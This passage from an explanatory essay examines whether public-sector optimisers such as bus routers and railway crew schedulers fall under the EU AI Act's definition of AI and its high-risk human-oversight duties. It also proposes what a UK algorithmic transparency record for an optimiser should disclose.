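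The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) criticised an earlier version of the guidelines, but the passages it quoted are also in the July 2025 text. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) notes that, according to the Act's recital, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modelling, and any one of these should be enough. It also calls the guidelines' reference to years of use "bizarre". The criticism is fair and matters particularly for optimisers, because branch and bound dates from around 1960, and a method's age doesn't change its effects on people, such as a child having to get up at six.

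The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also says that no automatic list of covered systems is possible, and that the vast majority of AI systems will not be subject to any duties under the Act.

### A bus router and a crew scheduler

Article 14 covers an optimiser only if the Act also treats its use as high-risk. The listed uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, assigning people to schools, and allocating work based on individual behaviour or personal characteristics. Planning bus routes does not obviously match any of them. Whether Article 14 covers a crew scheduler depends on how the scheduler works.

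| System | Is it AI under the guidelines? | Is the use high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Bus router with an exact search | Arguably | Probably not |
| Bus router with a hand-written heuristic | Probably not | Probably not |
| Bus router that learns travel times from data | Unclear | Probably not |
| Crew scheduler that builds duties without considering who will work them | Depends on the method | Probably not |
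| Crew scheduler that assigns duties according to each guard's conduct | Depends on the method | Yes |

The Dutch railways' TURNI resembles the scheduler that ignores who will do the work. The later test at Utrecht took account of each guard's past work on difficult trains, but whether that counts as individual behaviour is debatable, since the guards did not choose those trains. A scheduler would much more clearly be using individual behaviour if it used guards' records of calming passengers to decide who worked on the lines with the most aggression.

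Under the guidelines, a heuristic is more likely than an exact search to fall outside the Act, although officials have more reason to be careful with a heuristic because its plans usually come without an optimality gap. The guidelines also exclude some machine learning that estimates the inputs to an optimisation problem, so software that estimates inputs such as travel times might fall outside the Act too. The Italian and Dutch rules avoid this problem because they apply to the public body's decision, whatever kind of software the body used.

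Public bodies also have longer to prepare for Article 14. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as allocating work, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A railway that uses a covered crew scheduler has until December 2027, but its guards can already use their rights under the GDPR if the roster meets the conditions.

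### Public records of algorithms

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common format for describing the algorithms they use. Each record covers what a tool is for, who is responsible for it, how it works, what data it uses and what part people play in the decision. Government policy requires central departments to use the standard. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, so officials do not have to settle whether an optimiser is AI before publishing a record of it.

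NHS Blood and Transplant's public record of its organ offering schemes shows how useful this kind of information can be, since it let readers see how old the liver model was. But those schemes use ranking rules, and a record for an optimiser would need some further details:

- the objective, including any weights or order of priority
- the constraints, and who set each of them
- the optimality gap when the search stopped, and any rule for choosing between near-equal plans
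- the main things the model leaves out
- what happened when analysts changed the doubtful inputs

Most of this would be short, and readers would not need to follow an algorithm's search to understand any of it. For example, officials could state the objective of the UK's kidney sharing scheme by printing its five ranked criteria.
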